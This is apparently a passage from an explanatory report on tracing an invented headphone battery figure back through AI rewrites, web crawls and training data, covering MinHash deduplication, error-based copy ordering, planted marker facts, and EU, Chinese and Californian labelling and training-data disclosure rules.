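Hohensinner and colleagues point out that sources can change and that earlier versions may become inaccessible. Suppose the editor of the first headphone site corrects the battery life to 30 hours in July. Someone who checks the site the following year will find that it contradicts model D and may rule it out as a source. They would need the June copy to see what the crawler collected.

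A deleted page causes the opposite problem if nobody archived it, because the oldest surviving rewrite then looks like the original. An investigator should therefore assume that the earliest page they can find may have had a source of its own.

Dates on the pages themselves can also mislead. Some site owners change the date whenever they update an article, and others can enter any date they like. Most pages have no date in their code. For each page, Common Crawl supplies one file with the full HTML and another with only the body text. An investigator should use the first, because the second omits the hidden date field and the links.

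### Visits and citations

A website's server log doesn't show what a developer did with a page after a crawler fetched it, and may not identify the developer. If D's developer downloaded the page from Common Crawl, the log will show a visit by CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. Any number of companies can then train on that copy without visiting the site.

An agent that fetches a page to answer a question provides better evidence if the investigator both asks the question and runs the site. The owner of the headphone site could ask system C about battery life and check the log for a visit by C's agent in the next few seconds. A visit would connect the question to the page, but the lack of one would prove little because C might have used a stored copy, as Doubao may have done when it cited posts the Fudan team had deleted.

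The links in an answer show which pages the assistant cited, but they don't show which pages affected the answer. Pang and colleagues define the influence of a retrieved document by how sensitive the probability of the answer is to that document. C's operator could measure this by running the question again without the page, which takes far less computation than retraining a model.

As with training documents, the operator would have to remove all three headphone guides at once, because any copy left in place could keep the answer the same.

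### Finding the copies

Near-duplicate detection groups pages by their shared wording. The software cuts each page into overlapping runs of, for example, five words, and compares the two sets:

similarity = runs found on both pages / different runs on the two pages together

If two pages have 800 different runs each and share 600, there are 1,000 different runs in total and the similarity is 0.6.

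Comparing billions of pages this way would take too long. MinHash, the method the Olmo 3 team used, converts every run into a number and keeps only the lowest number from each page. The lowest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of the 1,000 runs, and it is the lowest on both pages only if it comes from one of the 600 shared runs. The two pages therefore have the same lowest number with probability 0.6. Repeating this with 100 different ways of converting runs into numbers gives each page a list of 100 numbers. Two pages with a similarity of 0.6 should match on about 60 of them.

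This works well for pages copied with small changes. But if a rewrite replaces every fifth word, each five-word run contains a changed word and the similarity falls to zero.

An investigator can look for reworded copies by comparing claims, such as prices and measurements, and the order of the arguments. Two independent reviews of the same headphones will also agree on many facts, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying.

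### Putting the copies in order

Researchers can use mistakes to work out which web page was copied from which. Editors have long done the same with surviving manuscripts to reconstruct a lost text.

Suppose A's guide gives the invented battery life and falsely claims that the headphones come in green. Both of B's rewrites repeat these errors, and one also gives the weight as 520 grams instead of 250. If a fourth guide later appears with all three errors, the simplest explanation is that its writer used the rewrite with the wrong weight.

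The rewrite could instead have come from the fourth guide, and A's guide could have come from either of them if somebody had corrected the weight. A copyist is less likely to correct an error that is hard to notice, such as a colour that doesn't exist. Archive dates can also help, because a page captured in June can't have been copied from one first published in August.

AI makes this method less reliable. A model that rewrites a page often corrects spelling mistakes and other errors that would have revealed the source. It may also combine several pages, as GPT-5-nano did in the NAVER experiment, so an article can contain errors from more than one source and won't fit into a simple family tree.

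Two pages can also share an error because their editors asked model A the same question. The error then came from the model, but a search for the original page will find whichever page was archived first.

### Three pages, one source

Agreement between pages is stronger evidence when their writers worked independently. Suppose guides of this kind give the correct battery life 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise give one of ten wrong figures, each equally likely. If three writers work independently and arrive at the same figure, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it is correct. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 70 per cent.

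An investigator often won't know whether the three matching figures were copied or produced independently. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the figure has a 78 per cent chance of being correct. This is much closer to the 70 per cent for copied figures than to the 99.9 per cent for independent ones, because three identical figures are a sign of copying.

A search assistant should therefore give a group of copies little more weight than a single page.

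### Facts planted in advance

Pang and colleagues distinguish between methods that add a marker, such as a watermark, before anyone trains or uses the model, and methods that infer the source from ordinary output afterwards.

A planted fact, such as an invented name or number, is also a marker. Because it is part of a text's meaning rather than its wording, it can survive a paraphrase, a translation or a conversation between two people.

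The marker has to be one that a model is unlikely to produce by chance. The figure 47 is a poor choice, because several models might produce it. A random six-digit number is better, because the chance of guessing it is one in a million. As a further check, the researcher can ask the model about similar invented facts that nobody has published.

A researcher can trace the path by publishing a different version of a page on each site. If three sites each give a different number, the number in a model's answer will show which site it came from, directly or through a copy. Twenty details with two possible forms each would allow more than a million distinct versions. Asking the model with web search turned off would then help show whether it learned the number in training or retrieved it from the web.

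A failed test is harder to interpret. Suppose a crawler collects a page half the time, the developer's filters keep one page in five, and a model has a 5 per cent chance of learning a fact it has seen once. Each planted fact then has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in the model's answers, so a researcher would need to plant about 600 separate facts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one appears. Repeating one fact on hundreds of pages would improve the odds, but the test would no longer show what happens to an ordinary page.

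Planted facts can also mislead people, as when the invented statistics from stateglobe.com ended up in a bank's research note. Planting a harmless detail, such as the name of a fictional street in a story, reduces this risk.

The method's main limitation is that it can't be applied retroactively. A researcher who starts today can learn whether new claims reach future models, but not where D got the 47 hours.

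### What the law requires

Several recent laws require AI companies to mark generated content or describe their training data. The table shows how much these laws would help trace web text.

| Rule | Applies from | Covers text? | Identifies individual pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), marking | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d), training summary | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | Yes | No |
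| China's measures for labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Partly, through a content number in a file's metadata |
| California's AB 2013, training data | 1 January 2026 | Yes | No |
| California's SB 942, content disclosure, as amended in 2025 | 2 August 2026 | No; images, video and audio only | No |

The later date for marking comes from the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the law gave existing systems four extra months. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, it did not change the dates for general-purpose models, including the date for the training summary. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL points out that content published before the transparency duties began doesn't need to be labelled retroactively, so older pages will stay unmarked.

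A voluntary EU code sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers that sign it must watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens. That is about 150 English words, so the headphone guides would qualify but many product reviews and forum posts wouldn't.

The code also recommends recording the details an investigator would most want, which PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists as the system, provider, time of creation, model version and type of operation. It adds that a system should preserve any such metadata in content it receives from another system. If A's guide were a PDF with signed metadata, the code would recommend that B pass on A's details. But the site owners pasted plain text into B, and plain text can't carry metadata.

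By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service. Investigators would then not have to approach each company in turn. But a shared search could also produce more false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human-written pages, together they will wrongly flag about 18 per cent.

PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) reports that providers may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts. Providers must delete the submitted text after the check, but the user can download a signed result with the time and a hash of the text. An investigator could later use this result to prove which text they had tested.

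On 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, although the law's marking duty can apply to companies that haven't signed.

Another part of Article 50 requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but it wouldn't require C to reveal that it had relied on AI-written guides. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) also exclude calls between machines if the output isn't meant to reach a person.

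Under the EU template for training summaries, developers list the largest sources of their crawled text by domain, so a small shopping site would probably not appear. Under California's AB 2013, developers give a general description of their datasets, including when they collected the data and whether they used synthetic data. Neither disclosure would show whether the June copies of the headphone guides remained after filtering.

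China's rules come closest to identifying individual texts. They require visible labels on some AI-generated text, and they require files to carry hidden metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The number could be used to trace the file to one output, but it is lost when someone copies the words into a web page. A user can also request text without a visible label, in which case the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

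### From model D back to system A

Suppose an investigator notices D's answer of "47 hours" and finds the three guides in Common Crawl. The first record the investigator lacks is the developer's list of training files, which would show whether D was trained on the guides. Measuring their effect would require retraining D.

The next step is to work out the order in which the guides were written. Their shared errors suggest a common source, and differences in wording suggest that two are rewrites. B's log of what the site owners pasted in is missing. A watermark from B might survive in the two rewrites, but although it would identify B, it would not show what text B had received.

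The investigator then has to identify the writer of the oldest guide. Its style or a watermark might point to the company that makes A, but the investigator still lacks the prompt and answer, which would be in that company's log. If the company has deleted the log, the editor's chat history may contain the only remaining copy.

Finally, A's figure has no earlier source page, because in this example A generated a plausible number. A's log could show that it hadn't searched the web before answering, but no record could rule out that some text in its training data had made 47 more likely.

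The search would also miss the shopper's forum post that the headphones "easily do two days". Only the shopper could say whether the claim came from C or from using the headphones.

Each uncertain step makes the whole reconstruction less reliable. Suppose the investigator is 75 per cent sure that D learned the figure from the guides, 75 per cent sure that two of them are rewrites of the third, and 75 per cent sure that A wrote that one. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is:

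0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

To be 90 per cent sure of the whole path, the investigator would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each step.

The judgements may not be independent, because one mistaken date could affect several of them. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance that all three are correct could be from 25 to 75 per cent. The investigator could also identify the origin correctly but get the path wrong. For example, D may have learned the figure only from a rewrite, even though it originally came from A.

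### Which records would help most?

A private lookup service for generated text would probably help most with this trace. Each AI company would store a fingerprint, such as a MinHash list, of every long answer and check pages submitted by approved investigators against these fingerprints. If A's company confirmed the first guide and B's company confirmed both the pasted text and the rewrites, only the link to D would remain uncertain, and the chance of having the whole path right would rise from 42 to 75 per cent.

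The EU code treats this kind of logging as optional. PLMJ notes that it suits text better than images or sound but isn't enough on its own to meet the marking requirements. Storage would be affordable for a large company. A fingerprint of 128 numbers takes up about a kilobyte, so fingerprinting a billion answers a day would require about 370 terabytes a year.

The greater drawback is the risk to privacy. Someone could submit a colleague's letter to find out whether AI had written it, or guess the wording of a private answer and test the guess. B's company would also have to store fingerprints of text that its users pasted in, which may include other people's messages. Limiting searches to long passages from public web pages would reduce these risks, though a heavily reworded page would then be even harder to match.

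Tracing the link to D requires an index from the developer that lists the address, capture time and fingerprint of every page it used in training. At 120 bytes per page, an index of 10 billion pages would take up only 1.2 terabytes. But a public index would reveal how the developer selects its data and could help copyright owners sue. An independent auditor could instead hold the index and answer questions about individual pages.

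For C, the most useful record would be a list of all the pages in its input, including those it didn't cite. The operator could easily show this list to the user. Keeping it for later investigations would be more intrusive, because the pages an assistant reads can reveal that its user is ill or plans to change jobs.

Publishers could also declare which model wrote a page and which pages it drew on. The declaration would take up almost no space and would preserve the link between the guides, but a dishonest publisher could omit or invent it. Signing the metadata would make later changes detectable. The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) warned in its comments on a draft of the EU code that people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. A record that names the model and the date can be useful without naming the person who typed the prompt.
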